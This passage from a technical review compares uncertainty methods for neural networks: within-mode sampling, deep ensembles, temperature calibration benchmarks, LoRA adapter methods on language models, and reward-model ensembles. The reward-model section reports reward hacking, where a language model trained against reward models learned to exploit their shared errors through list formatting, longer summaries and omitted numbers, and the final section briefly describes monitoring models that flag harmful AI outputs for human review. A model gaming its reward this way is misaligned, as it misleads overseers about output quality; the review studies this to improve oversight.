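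The amount of data probably matters more. Where the data determine the weights well, the posterior variance around a peak shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples instead of 1,000, the typical distance from the peak is about 32 times smaller, so samples from one mode are nearly identical. Differences between modes need not shrink in the same way. When Hülskamp and colleagues increased the number of synthetic training datasets beyond about 10,000, the share of predictions on which two separately trained networks disagreed fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Their main ensembles could train on more than a million datasets per member. The airfoil network had only about 1,000 training rows for its 700 weights, which leaves far more uncertainty for a chain to explore. The image networks had many more weights than training images, so they may also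 have had considerable uncertainty around each solution.

How well the baseline networks were trained could explain much of the remaining difference in results. Hülskamp and colleagues searched extensively for good training settings and kept each member's weights from the point of lowest validation loss, which left their chains little to improve. The plain networks in the CIFAR-10 and Imagenette comparisons were much further from the best known performance, and sampling raised their accuracy as well as their log predictive density. This fits the ImageNet results of Fort and colleagues, in which better-converged networks gained less from local averaging. Sommer and Rügamer also cite a 73-million-weight image network for which sampling beat SWA, but that comparison doesn't show whether sampling would beat a well-trained deep ensemble.

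A direct test would continue training every member for as many steps as its chain takes, with the same prior but without the noise, and then compare one network from each run with one sample from each chain. If the two sets of networks did equally well, the benefit of sampling would come from longer or better-regularized training. If the samples did better, the noise itself would be useful, either by leading to better weights or by making the members more diverse.

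## Benchmark comparisons with recalibration and shifted data

Each study of sampling trained its own networks, and some of the plain ensembles were so weak that it was unclear what sampling had added. Broad benchmarks reduce this problem by running many methods on the same networks and test data. Their rankings still depend heavily on whether every method gets a fitted temperature before scoring and how far the test data differ from the training data.

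### Scoring at a fitted temperature

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) trained more than a thousand networks to compare nine ways of averaging predictions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They argue that log-likelihoods are comparable only when each method uses its own best temperature, since raw scores partly measure overconfidence that adjusting the temperature would remove.

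They randomly split the test set into two halves and score each half with the temperature fitted on the other. They average the results over five such splits.

The correction can change a ranking, as the following example shows. Suppose a two-class test set has equal numbers of easy and hard inputs. A plain ensemble gives its chosen class a probability of 0.982 on easy inputs and 0.832 on hard ones, but is right only 88% and 69% of the time. Sampling around each member lowers these probabilities to 0.92 and 0.75 without changing any chosen class.

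| Prediction | Confidence, easy inputs | Confidence, hard inputs | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.982 | 0.832 | 0.589 |
| With sampling | 0.920 | 0.750 | 0.502 |
| Plain ensemble, T = 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.690 | 0.4930 |
| With sampling, T = 1.26 | 0.873 | 0.705 | 0.4934 |

Before recalibration, within-mode sampling appears to lower the loss by 0.087 compared with the plain ensemble. When both methods use a fitted temperature, the plain ensemble's loss is 0.0004 lower. Its logits were twice as large as they should have been on both kinds of input, so a single temperature could correct them.

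On CIFAR-10, dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation of all the weights had better log-likelihood than a single network before temperature scaling. After temperature scaling, the single network came close to all three on every architecture except VGG-16. There, variational inference and Laplace, each with ten samples, had negative log-likelihoods of 0.184 and 0.201, compared with 0.223 for the single network, so sampling did more than soften the predictions. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles of VGG-16 and of wide ResNets ranked first only after temperature scaling.

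Ashukha and colleagues also warn against comparing methods by how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Each model makes different mistakes, so each AUROC is computed on a different classification problem. A model that no longer makes easy mistakes may score worse because only hard ones remain. The warning applies to the GPT-2 comparison between last-layer sampling and sampling of all weights, unless both samplers made the same mistakes. It doesn't apply to most tests with unfamiliar images, where every method separates the same two sets.

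### How many independent networks a method is worth

Differences in log-likelihood are hard to interpret across datasets, so the same study converts them into a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent of method m with k samples is the smallest l ≥ 1 for which

CLL_ensemble(l) ≥ CLL_m(k)

where CLL is the log-likelihood at the fitted temperature and l is the size of a deep ensemble, with straight-line interpolation between whole numbers. Suppose ensembles of four and five networks score −0.166 and −0.156. A method that scores −0.160 is then worth 4.6 networks.

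The table gives this measure for 100 samples per method, all from 2020.

| Method | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 6.3 |
| Cyclical sampling | 10.5 | 4.1 | 28.2 | 13.3 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
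| Laplace, all weights | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Dropout | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | – |

Methods that stay near one solution soon gain little from additional samples. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, SWAG with 10 samples performed as well as a deep ensemble of 2.9 networks. This equivalent size rose to 4.4 with 50 samples and 4.6 with 100. For snapshot ensembles, it rose from 21.9 with 50 samples to 33.8 with 100.

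The measure counts evaluations, which puts methods with few training runs at a disadvantage. One hundred snapshots took 4,000 epochs here, while 34 independent VGG-16 networks would take about 13,500. Across the CIFAR experiments, methods that collect networks along a training run needed two to five times fewer epochs than deep ensembles of the same quality, but up to 25 times as many evaluations. SWAG is a good option for someone with only enough compute for one long run, since it matches the quality of a deep ensemble of 4.6 networks.

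Averaging an ordinary network's predictions over random crops and flips of the test image needs no sampler and no extra training, so a study of within-mode sampling ought to include it as a baseline. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-164 that averaged over ten such copies of each image had a negative log likelihood of 0.128 at its best temperature, the same as ten SWAG samples. SWAG was slightly better for VGG-16, at 0.171 against 0.174, and had a clearer lead for the wide ResNet, at 0.105 against 0.114.

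The altered images also show why a fitted temperature is needed. On ImageNet, giving each ensemble member a different random crop raised accuracy but lowered the ensemble's raw log-likelihood. With a fitted temperature, the same predictions beat those of the plain ensemble.

### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

A temperature can be fitted to each ensemble member or to their average. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) ask whether weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and early stopping should likewise be tuned for each member or for the ensemble as a whole. An ensemble's loss is its members' average loss minus the gain from averaging, and tuning each member separately ignores that gain. Fredsgaard and Schmidt call the resulting drop in performance the ensemble optimality gap.

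The ensembles had four networks each for CIFAR-10 photographs and for NCI1, a set of chemical-compound graphs, and eight each for forest-cover records and news articles. The table compares ensembles without temperature scaling, with a separate temperature for each member, and with one shared temperature chosen for the ensemble's prediction. For every ensemble, 5% of the training data was held out to fit the temperatures.

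| Task | ECE, unscaled | ECE, separate | ECE, shared | Negative log likelihood, unscaled | Negative log likelihood, separate | Negative log likelihood, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Chemical compounds | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| Forest cover | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| News articles | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.235 | 0.242 | 0.234 |

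Separate temperatures doubled the ECE on news articles. This is the underconfidence that Wu and Gales predicted for averages of calibrated members. The shared temperature was at least as good as separate ones everywhere, but it made calibration worse on the chemical compounds, where 5% of the data is only about 160 graphs. Fitting on very small held-back sets is risky. With 50 CIFAR-10 images, fitting a shared temperature raised the average negative log likelihood from 0.129 to 0.544, and results varied widely between runs.

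The best weight decay for the ensemble was usually weaker than the best for a single network. Tuning it for the ensemble reduced the error on chemical compounds from 19.2% to 18.5%, but only reduced the CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood from 0.129 to 0.127 and made no difference on news articles. Choosing the early stopping point for the ensemble instead of for each member had the clearest benefit. The members trained longer and their own probabilities generally got worse, but the ensemble's error and log-likelihood improved on all four tasks. Fitting a temperature after that brought no significant further benefit.

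That last result matters for within-mode sampling, although the study includes no samplers. If a well-tuned plain ensemble is only slightly overconfident, a sampler that mainly softens predictions adds little. The result also supports choosing a common sampling width for the whole ensemble, as Jordahn and colleagues' results suggested.

### Real shifts and signed calibration error

A temperature fitted on familiar data may be wrong for unfamiliar data, so we can't infer from recalibration how methods behave under distribution shift. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared a few popular methods on shifted data. According to *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, deep ensembles did best and variational inference worst.

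*Beyond Deep Ensembles* extends that work to newer methods and to WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. WILDS includes camera-trap photographs from new locations, satellite images from other years, and microscope images of cells from new experimental batches. The study also builds ensembles of the local samplers, which the 2020 benchmark left out.

Ordinary ECE hides the direction of an error, so the study adds a signed version:

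signed ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) (accuracy_m − confidence_m)

where bin m holds n_m of the n predictions. A negative value means overconfidence and a positive one underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have 0.6 and 0.7, the signed error is zero while the ECE is 0.10. In these experiments the two measures usually had nearly the same size, because most models erred in one direction almost throughout.

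The table gives negative log likelihoods on the shifted test data, with signed ECE in brackets. The ensembles had five members.

| Task | Single network | SWAG | Deep ensemble | SWAG ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 1.514 (−0.140) | 1.317 (−0.117) | 1.068 (−0.015) | 1.009 (−0.033) |
| Satellite images | 3.503 (−0.353) | 3.150 (−0.327) | 2.141 (−0.128) | 2.016 (−0.124) |
| Cells | 7.197 (−0.262) | 7.549 (−0.301) | 5.677 (−0.061) | 5.824 (−0.078) |

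Going from one network to five helped far more than adding SWAG to the five. On camera traps, the improvements were 0.446 and 0.059, respectively, and on cells SWAG made the ensemble worse. The benefit of ensembling is more surprising because the networks started from the same pretrained weights, and only their last layers were initialized separately. The two text tasks, which involve fine-tuning a language model, gave different results and belong with the evidence on such models.

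On camera traps, the SWAG ensemble was more overconfident than the plain one, so softer predictions can't explain the improvement. The SWAG ensemble was also more accurate (76.2% against 75.2%), and a single SWAG model was more accurate than a single network. The members had probably moved to better weights, as in the earlier SWAG experiments, but the comparison includes no ensemble of SWA networks to confirm this.

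CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage show the opposite pattern.

| Damage level | Accuracy, plain / SWAG ensemble | Negative log likelihood, plain / SWAG ensemble | Signed ECE, plain / SWAG ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% / 94.0% | 0.174 / 0.258 | +0.003 / +0.099 |
| 1 | 90.3% / 90.0% | 0.305 / 0.383 | −0.003 / +0.117 |
| 3 | 83.8% / 83.9% | 0.518 / 0.556 | −0.027 / +0.117 |
| 5 | 73.3% / 72.8% | 0.937 / 0.841 | −0.075 / +0.082 |

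At every level of damage, the two ensembles had practically the same accuracy and the SWAG ensemble was underconfident. It did much worse than the plain ensemble on clean images and better only on the most damaged ones, where the plain ensemble had become overconfident. This looks more like a fixed reduction in confidence than like confidence that better tracks accuracy. However, the difference in average confidence between the two ensembles grew from 0.10 on clean images to 0.16 at level 5, which is some evidence for the more favorable reading. A fairer test would fit a temperature for each ensemble on clean images and then score both on the damaged ones. The plain ensemble would hardly change, while the SWAG ensemble would become more confident and would probably lose much of its lead.

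The same study compared the ensembles' predictions with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On clean images, the SWAG ensemble was closer to this reference than the plain ensemble was, but it predicted less well. The reference had a negative log likelihood of 0.320, much worse than the plain ensemble's 0.174, so being closer to it did not indicate better predictions here. Critics also doubt that the reference samples represent the true posterior.

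### Ensembles that were poorly calibrated

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* reports both overconfident and underconfident predictions on its regression tasks. On a task that estimates the wealth of African districts from satellite images, the deep ensemble's confidence intervals contained the true value about 28 percentage points less often than they should have, averaged over confidence levels. The shortfall was 38 points for a single network and 28 for a SWAG ensemble.

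The likely cause is the noise level assumed for every network. The experiment fixed the noise standard deviation at 0.1, the value a single network had learned in training, but the ensemble's typical error on the shifted data was about 0.5. Disagreement among five networks would have had to supply nearly all the missing uncertainty, and small variations around each network could hardly do that.

On a small dataset about the energy needs of buildings, the ensemble was underconfident. Averaging the networks' predictions cut the mean squared error from 1.76 to 0.18, but the ensemble's intervals contained the true value 27 percentage points too often, while a single network's coverage was off by about 5 points. The ensemble still had the better log-likelihood. Adding within-mode sampling would have widened its intervals, which were already too wide.

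### Would one larger network do as well?

These comparisons hold the size of each network fixed. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) relaxed that condition and asked whether a larger single network can match an ensemble on shifted data.

Earlier work established that a network's accuracy on familiar data largely predicts its accuracy on a given shifted dataset. A method is "effectively robust" only if it does better on the shifted data than this relationship predicts. One study plotted the relationship for 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, then added ensembles of four. The ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for accuracy, log-likelihood, Brier score and a squared version of calibration error. Ensembles that mixed different network designs also followed it, as did dropout and BatchEnsemble.

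They also compared improvements image by image. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had nearly the same Brier score, both on CIFAR-10 and on a newly collected version of its test set. The ensemble improved over a single ResNet-18 mostly on the same images as the wider network did. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about what they would expect from two ensembles of equal quality.

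They also found that members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each member was less certain about those images too. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, members disagreed nearly as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution about reading disagreement as a separate, epistemic kind of uncertainty.

Disagreement still rises on unfamiliar images, but this result suggests that for image classifiers the members' own uncertainty already provides most of the same warning. This may not hold for regression networks that predict their own noise. In the El Niño ensembles of McAfee and Barnes, for example, disagreement remained the more reliable warning under shift.

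Another objection is practical, and Abe and colleagues largely concede it. A larger network that matches an ensemble is easy to identify after someone has trained dozens of candidates, but training one on purpose isn't always easy. Ensembling, by contrast, improves whatever network a user already has. Abe and colleagues see only practical reasons like these to prefer an ensemble to a well-chosen single network.

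The test of effective robustness has a weakness when applied to log scores, as within-mode sampling shows. On CIFAR-10, the SWAG ensemble had a worse log-likelihood than the plain ensemble on clean images but a better one on badly damaged images, so it would look robust relative to the plain ensemble. Raising the plain ensemble's temperature could have a similar effect. Accuracy is harder to distort in this way, and the SWAG ensemble was no more accurate than the plain ensemble.

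### Why one method ranks above another

A ranking under common conditions helps a user choose which procedure to try first, but it is much weaker evidence of why one procedure outperforms another. In the 2020 benchmark, log-likelihood at the fitted temperature had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so a high rank may simply mean that a method produced more accurate networks. About 70 snapshots of the wide ResNet matched 100 independent networks, but Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks had trained too briefly. SWAG's score also includes any benefit from moving to the SWA mean, which the plain networks didn't receive.

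A low benchmark ranking can also be misleading. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, a last-layer Laplace approximation with 10 samples reduced accuracy on the shifted cell images from 8.3% to 1.0%. Accuracy recovered to 6.1% with 100 samples, which means that much of the drop came from using too few samples.

No benchmark here isolates what within-mode sampling adds to a recalibrated ensemble. Ashukha and colleagues fitted temperatures but sampled only around single networks. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* tested ensembles of samplers, but without recalibration or SWA controls. Jordahn and colleagues included SWA controls but did not fit a temperature to the final average. The missing experiment would compare plain, SWA and SWAG ensembles of the same size, each with a temperature fitted to its final average, on both familiar and shifted data. It would need no training beyond what Jordahn and colleagues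 have already done.

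## Language models fine-tuned from one pretrained network

Most of the ensembles described so far consist of networks trained from separate random starts. This is rarely practical for language models because pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text, takes a great deal of computation. Most users instead download one pretrained network and fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on their own task. Ten fine-tuned copies share nearly all of their training. If they also stay close together, an ensemble of them amounts to sampling around one mode, and the choice between more modes and more samples per mode mostly disappears.

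### What a shared start does to diversity

Early evidence that copies fine-tuned from one pretrained network stay in the same basin came from image classifiers. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that, when the new task has little data, an ensemble of several pretrained networks beats one made by fine-tuning a single pretrained network several times. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) found the same gap in ensembles of five. Accuracy hardly dropped along straight lines between copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, so by the barrier test they shared a basin. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) concludes that research on fine-tuned ensembles should focus on the region around the pretrained solution.

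Starting from the same pretrained weights doesn't remove all diversity between ensemble members. The camera-trap ensembles in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* started this way and still beat single networks by a wide margin. But on that study's text tasks, ensembles of a fine-tuned language model did not bring the usual improvement. Last-layer variational inference had the best accuracy on those tasks, and SWAG had the best calibration.

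Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how diversity depends on shared training. Their main measure, spread, is the averaging gain for an ensemble that averages log probabilities instead of probabilities. They took partly trained models and continued training several copies of each, with the data in a different order for each copy. The later the copies separated, the smaller their spread, and the decline followed a power law. They infer that ensembles of fine-tuned models, and methods such as SWAG that sample late in training, have much less diversity than separately trained models. This seems likely, although fine-tuning also changes the data and the task, which could increase or reduce the differences between copies.

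Separate pretraining seems to become more useful as models grow. In one family of models that differ only in their random seeds, the fitted power laws imply that increasing the number of weights tenfold cuts disagreement by about 31% and the avoidable error that remains after ensembling by about 42%. Larger networks therefore become more alike, as the theory suggested, but their other avoidable errors shrink faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the avoidable error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that an ensemble becomes more competitive with one larger model of the same total size. However, few users can pretrain several large models.

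### Low-rank adapters

A common way to fine-tune a large model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter:

W = W₀ + BA

For a layer with d inputs and n outputs, A has r rows and d columns, and B has n rows and r columns. The rank r is small, often 8. If r is 8 and d and n are both 4,096, W₀ has 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% of that number. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model at first behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

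Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, used adapters to make ensembles practical. Five copies of a large language model often don't fit in memory, but five adapters add little to the memory needed for one copy. Adapters also train quickly. A typical run in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark by Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), took 5 to 20 minutes on one processor. Saving training runs, which was the main attraction of within-mode sampling, therefore matters less with adapters. However, additional runs may bring little diversity, and each ensemble member still needs its own pass through the whole model for every prediction.

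Adapters trained from different seeds can look far more diverse than they are. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 15 adapters trained to predict brain activity. The weight updates BA from two seeds were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, yet the adapters computed nearly the same function. The updates differed because each seed draws its own random matrix A, which changes little during training and fixes the directions in which the update can point. The part of a prediction that was specific to one seed had a correlation of −0.003 with the measured brain activity, so averaging over seeds removed noise without adding signal. Adding seeds helped slightly up to about 12 members, while adding a member built on a different pretrained network still improved accuracy.

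*On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (Dold, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) reports loss barriers on the straight lines between independently trained adapters for a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, though curved paths avoided them. This seems to contradict the idea of a shared basin, but part of the barrier may come from the way the matrices A and B encode the update BA. Reversing the sign of every entry in both matrices leaves BA unchanged, but halfway between the original and the reversed copy both matrices are zero, so the adapter does nothing. A barrier between two adapters is therefore weak evidence that they make different predictions.

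### What each method samples

Samplawski and colleagues compared the main methods on the same models and data. Each method averages ten passes through the network, except the Laplace approximation, which samples the logits directly.

| Method | What varies | What sets the amount of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter ensemble | The whole adapter | Ten training runs with different seeds |
| Laplace | All adapter weights, in a linear approximation of the network | The curvature of the loss at the trained adapter, and the prior |
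| BLoB | Every entry of A | Variances learned during training |
| ScalaBL | r numbers placed between B and A | Variances learned during training |
| TFB | Entries of A, after ordinary training | A search for the most noise that raises the training loss by no more than about 0.3% |
| Dropout | Which parts of the adapter are switched off | A fixed rate of 10% |

BLoB and ScalaBL are variational methods with the same kind of objective as a variational last layer. They differ in how much they treat as uncertain. ScalaBL uses

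W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

and puts a Gaussian on the vector s only. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and r = 8, BLoB learns 32,768 variances and ScalaBL learns eight. This saving helps with large models. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) applied ScalaBL to a model with 32 billion weights, where the Laplace approximation ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor.

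Apart from the ensemble, all of these methods sample around a single adapter.

### Calibration with little and much data

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on Winogrande. Each question in this dataset is a sentence with a blank and two possible answers. The table lists figures for adapters trained on 640 questions, then for adapters trained on 10,234.

| Method | Accuracy, 640 | ECE, 640 | Negative log likelihood, 640 | Brier, 640 | ECE, 10,234 | Negative log likelihood, 10,234 |
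|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 76.0% | 0.227 | 2.614 | 0.459 | 0.053 | 0.362 |
| One adapter with a temperature | 76.0% | 0.126 | 0.583 | 0.366 | 0.058 | 0.369 |
| Ten adapters | 76.0% | 0.198 | 1.803 | 0.425 | 0.052 | 0.358 |
| Dropout | 75.9% | 0.225 | 2.373 | 0.456 | 0.053 | 0.359 |
| Laplace | 76.0% | 0.189 | 0.605 | 0.414 | 0.023 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 77.1% | 0.108 | 0.613 | 0.341 | 0.035 | 0.356 |
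| ScalaBL | 76.1% | 0.125 | 0.648 | 0.366 | 0.023 | 0.390 |
| TFB | 76.1% | 0.199 | 1.867 | 0.429 | 0.041 | 0.361 |

With 640 training questions, one adapter answered 76% of the questions correctly, but its negative log likelihood was 2.614, far worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every question. Its average confidence must have been close to 99%. Averaging ten adapters lowered the average confidence only to about 96%, so the adapters mostly agreed even when they were wrong, as one would expect from members with little between-mode diversity.

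Fitting a single temperature gave the best log likelihood. BLoB did better on ECE and the Brier score and was slightly more accurate, so it probably did more than rescale the outputs. It also needed no held-back labels, whereas the temperature was fitted on a validation set of 30,164 questions, 47 times as many as the adapter trained on. Fitting one number doesn't need that much data, and a user with that many labelled questions would do better to train on most of them. With 10,234 training questions, the differences between methods were small.

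The Laplace approximation was unreliable. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it raised the same model's ECE from 0.079 to 0.429 and lowered its accuracy from 91.2% to 87.9%. An ECE this large at such high accuracy points to severe underconfidence, as with the last-layer Laplace approximation on CIFAR-100. On the same questions, temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.028 and BLoB gave 0.030.

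Samplawski and colleagues conclude that samples from the better variational methods often beat deep ensembles and require less training, but their ensembles may not have been a fair baseline. On a task of matching plotted curves to equations, ten adapters for the 8-billion-weight image-and-text model had a negative log likelihood of 0.132, compared with 0.092 for a single adapter. Since the averaging gain is never negative, the ensemble's members must have been worse on average than the adapters in the single-adapter runs. Ensembles of both smaller models also did worse than a single adapter. The ensemble did well on other tasks. With 14 billion weights and 2,558 Winogrande questions, it scored 0.360, ahead of ScalaBL at 0.391, BLoB at 0.416 and a fitted temperature at 0.491.

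The benchmark includes neither a temperature fitted to the ensemble's average nor an ensemble of BLoB adapters, so it can't show whether sampling around each of several adapters would help.

Other comparisons do not fit easily into a simple ranking. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), an adapter ensemble beat a Laplace approximation on accuracy, log likelihood and Brier score for film-review sentences, but the Laplace approximation had a marginally lower ECE. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) tested an even smaller change to the pretrained weights. Each member adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices, which set how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. On science questions, adding a second member to a 7-billion-weight model improved average calibration, lowering the ECE from 12.1% to 8.5%, but the probabilities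 were no better overall, with negative log likelihood going from 0.77 to 0.78.

Disagreement among samples can help choose which examples to label next, and a temperature can't replace it for this purpose. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labeled examples of the equation task and repeatedly added the ten on which the samples disagreed most. For methods without samples, they added the ten with the highest entropy. All the sampling methods except Laplace reached better log likelihoods than the methods without samples, and ScalaBL did especially well. Adapter ensembles also did well, so the result supports using several weight settings more than any particular way of getting them. When the researchers added noise to medical images, the variational methods became suitably less confident in their mistakes, but a temperature did about as well.

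### Markov chains in Llama 3

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, ran Markov chains on the model's own weights instead of adapters. They fine-tuned the 218 million weights in the last attention layer of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, on science textbooks. They used the small-batch sampler SGHMC both to collect samples along one chain and to run ten chains in parallel, keeping the final weights of each.

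The test used 100 scientific statements in English, each without its last word, and their translations into Samoan, which was absent from the fine-tuning data. Here the AUROC is the chance that a random Samoan statement scores higher than a random English one, either on total uncertainty or on disagreement alone.

| Model | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, disagreement | Loss on English | Loss on Samoan |
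|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 | 11.41 |
| One fine-tuned network | 0.80 | – | 4.20 | 9.87 |
| One chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 | 9.98 |
| Ten chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 | 9.83 |

Ten chains raised detection from 0.80 to 0.95, while the loss on English statements worsened from 4.20 to 4.40. The typical probability given to the correct word therefore fell from about 1.5% to 1.2%. The difference in loss may be partly luck, because the losses of single fine-tuned networks had a standard deviation of 0.14 between seeds.

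The single-chain result is the most relevant to within-mode sampling. The chain's samples disagreed less on Samoan, the unfamiliar language, than on English, so disagreement ranked the statements in the wrong order 83% of the time. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed in a single mode and collected nearly identical weights.

Sommer and Rügamer's *Position* paper lists the improvement from ten chains as evidence for sampling, but leaves out the failure of the single chain. Each of the ten chains contributed one sample, so the improvement came from differences between runs, not from averaging within a run. The result shows that runs from one pretrained network can disagree usefully, but not that the sampler's noise was necessary, because the experiment had no plain ensemble of ten fine-tuned networks. Such an ensemble would also have provided a disagreement score, and Duffield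 and colleagues themselves note that the added noise becomes very small when there is a lot of data.

The noise was tested on a much smaller film-review network trained from scratch. Test loss got worse as the sampling temperature was lowered towards zero, where parallel chains become a plain ensemble. Whether the same holds for a fine-tuned language model is still unknown.

### Reward models with different pretraining

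Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. It may find answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them, a problem researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should be harder to exploit if its members make different mistakes.

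Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that such ensembles of reward models effectively mitigate reward hacking, based on synthetic preference labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using human preference labels. Their design comes unusually close to comparing between-mode and within-mode diversity. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. An ensemble of five could then combine models from five pretraining seeds or from five fine-tuning runs of one pretrained network.

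All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but they differed more on answers selected for a high score. When one model picked the best of several answers, others from the same pretrained network also overrated its choice, while models with different pretraining rated it much lower. The gap remained as model size increased from 220 million to 3 billion weights.

The researchers used the largest reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries of online posts. They then used an even larger reward model to estimate how often the chosen summary beat one that the language model produced without this selection.

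| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Ensembles of reward models gained 2.0 points when their members differed only in fine-tuning seed and 4.7 when they differed in pretraining seed, so the first gain was a little over 40% of the second. The pretraining runs also used different samples of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. The judge that produced these scores was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and might have shared their errors. A separate language model used as a judge also rated the ensembles with different pretraining higher on the summaries, but its judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on the helpful-assistant task.

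Even different pretraining didn't stop every kind of reward hacking. Training against the ensemble raised the share of the assistant's answers formatted as lists to about 50%, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data had this format. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. The members all rewarded these habits, so averaging their scores couldn't correct the error and disagreement between them didn't reveal it. Penalizing disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average made little difference overall.

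Later methods reduce computation by using adapters or averaging the weights of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these methods vary only the fine-tuning, which is the weaker source of diversity. The 2026 branching experiments of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues support that concern, since copies that separated late in training had much less spread. The experiments measured next-token predictions, though, not resistance to reward hacking.

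### Uncertainty about weights and ambiguity in text

Disagreement between weight samples is harder to interpret for open-ended text than for multiple-choice questions or reward scores, which have a fixed set of outcomes. If one weight sample always completes a sentence with "sofa" and another always completes it with "couch", the entropy decomposition counts the difference as epistemic uncertainty, even though both words mean the same thing. Disagreement about the next word can therefore reflect differences in wording as well as differences in factual content.

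Probabilities from different weight samples can also be averaged either for each word or for each complete answer. Suppose one sample produces "5 mg twice daily" and another produces "10 mg once daily". If a program averages their probabilities for each word, and each sample's frequency doesn't depend on the dose, a quarter of the answers will be "10 mg twice daily", which is double the daily dose in either sample's answer. Averaging the probabilities of complete answers avoids this problem, but two correct answers in different words still count as disagreement. A measure based on meaning would need another model or a person to decide which answers are equivalent, and errors in that decision would affect the uncertainty estimate.

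For generated text, a distribution over weights is mathematically well defined, but it doesn't by itself define a probability that an answer is correct. Calibration requires a statement that can turn out true or false, so weight sampling is easiest to evaluate on tasks that supply one, such as Winogrande, where the model chooses between two answers.

Better answers from randomly changed weights are not evidence of good uncertainty estimates either. *Neural Thickets* (2026) makes many random changes to a pretrained model's weights, keeps the versions that do best on a task and takes a majority vote. This method was competitive with standard ways of training a model further, which the paper attributes to a high density of specialists around the pretrained weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then kept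 all the weights fixed and added random numbers to the output logits instead. This did as well or better on most reasoning tasks. The improvement seems to come from producing varied answers, selecting among them and voting, which do not require sampling the weights.

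## Uncertainty reports in AI safety decisions

A monitoring model can give each of an AI system's outputs a probability of harm. Its operator can usually check afterward whether an output caused harm, and so can compare the probabilities with what happened. The operator then has to use the probability to make a decision, such as whether to have a person review the output. Suppose a missed harmful output has a loss of 100 and a human review has a loss of 1. If the chance of harm is p, skipping the review has an expected loss of 100p, so review is worth it when p is above 1%.

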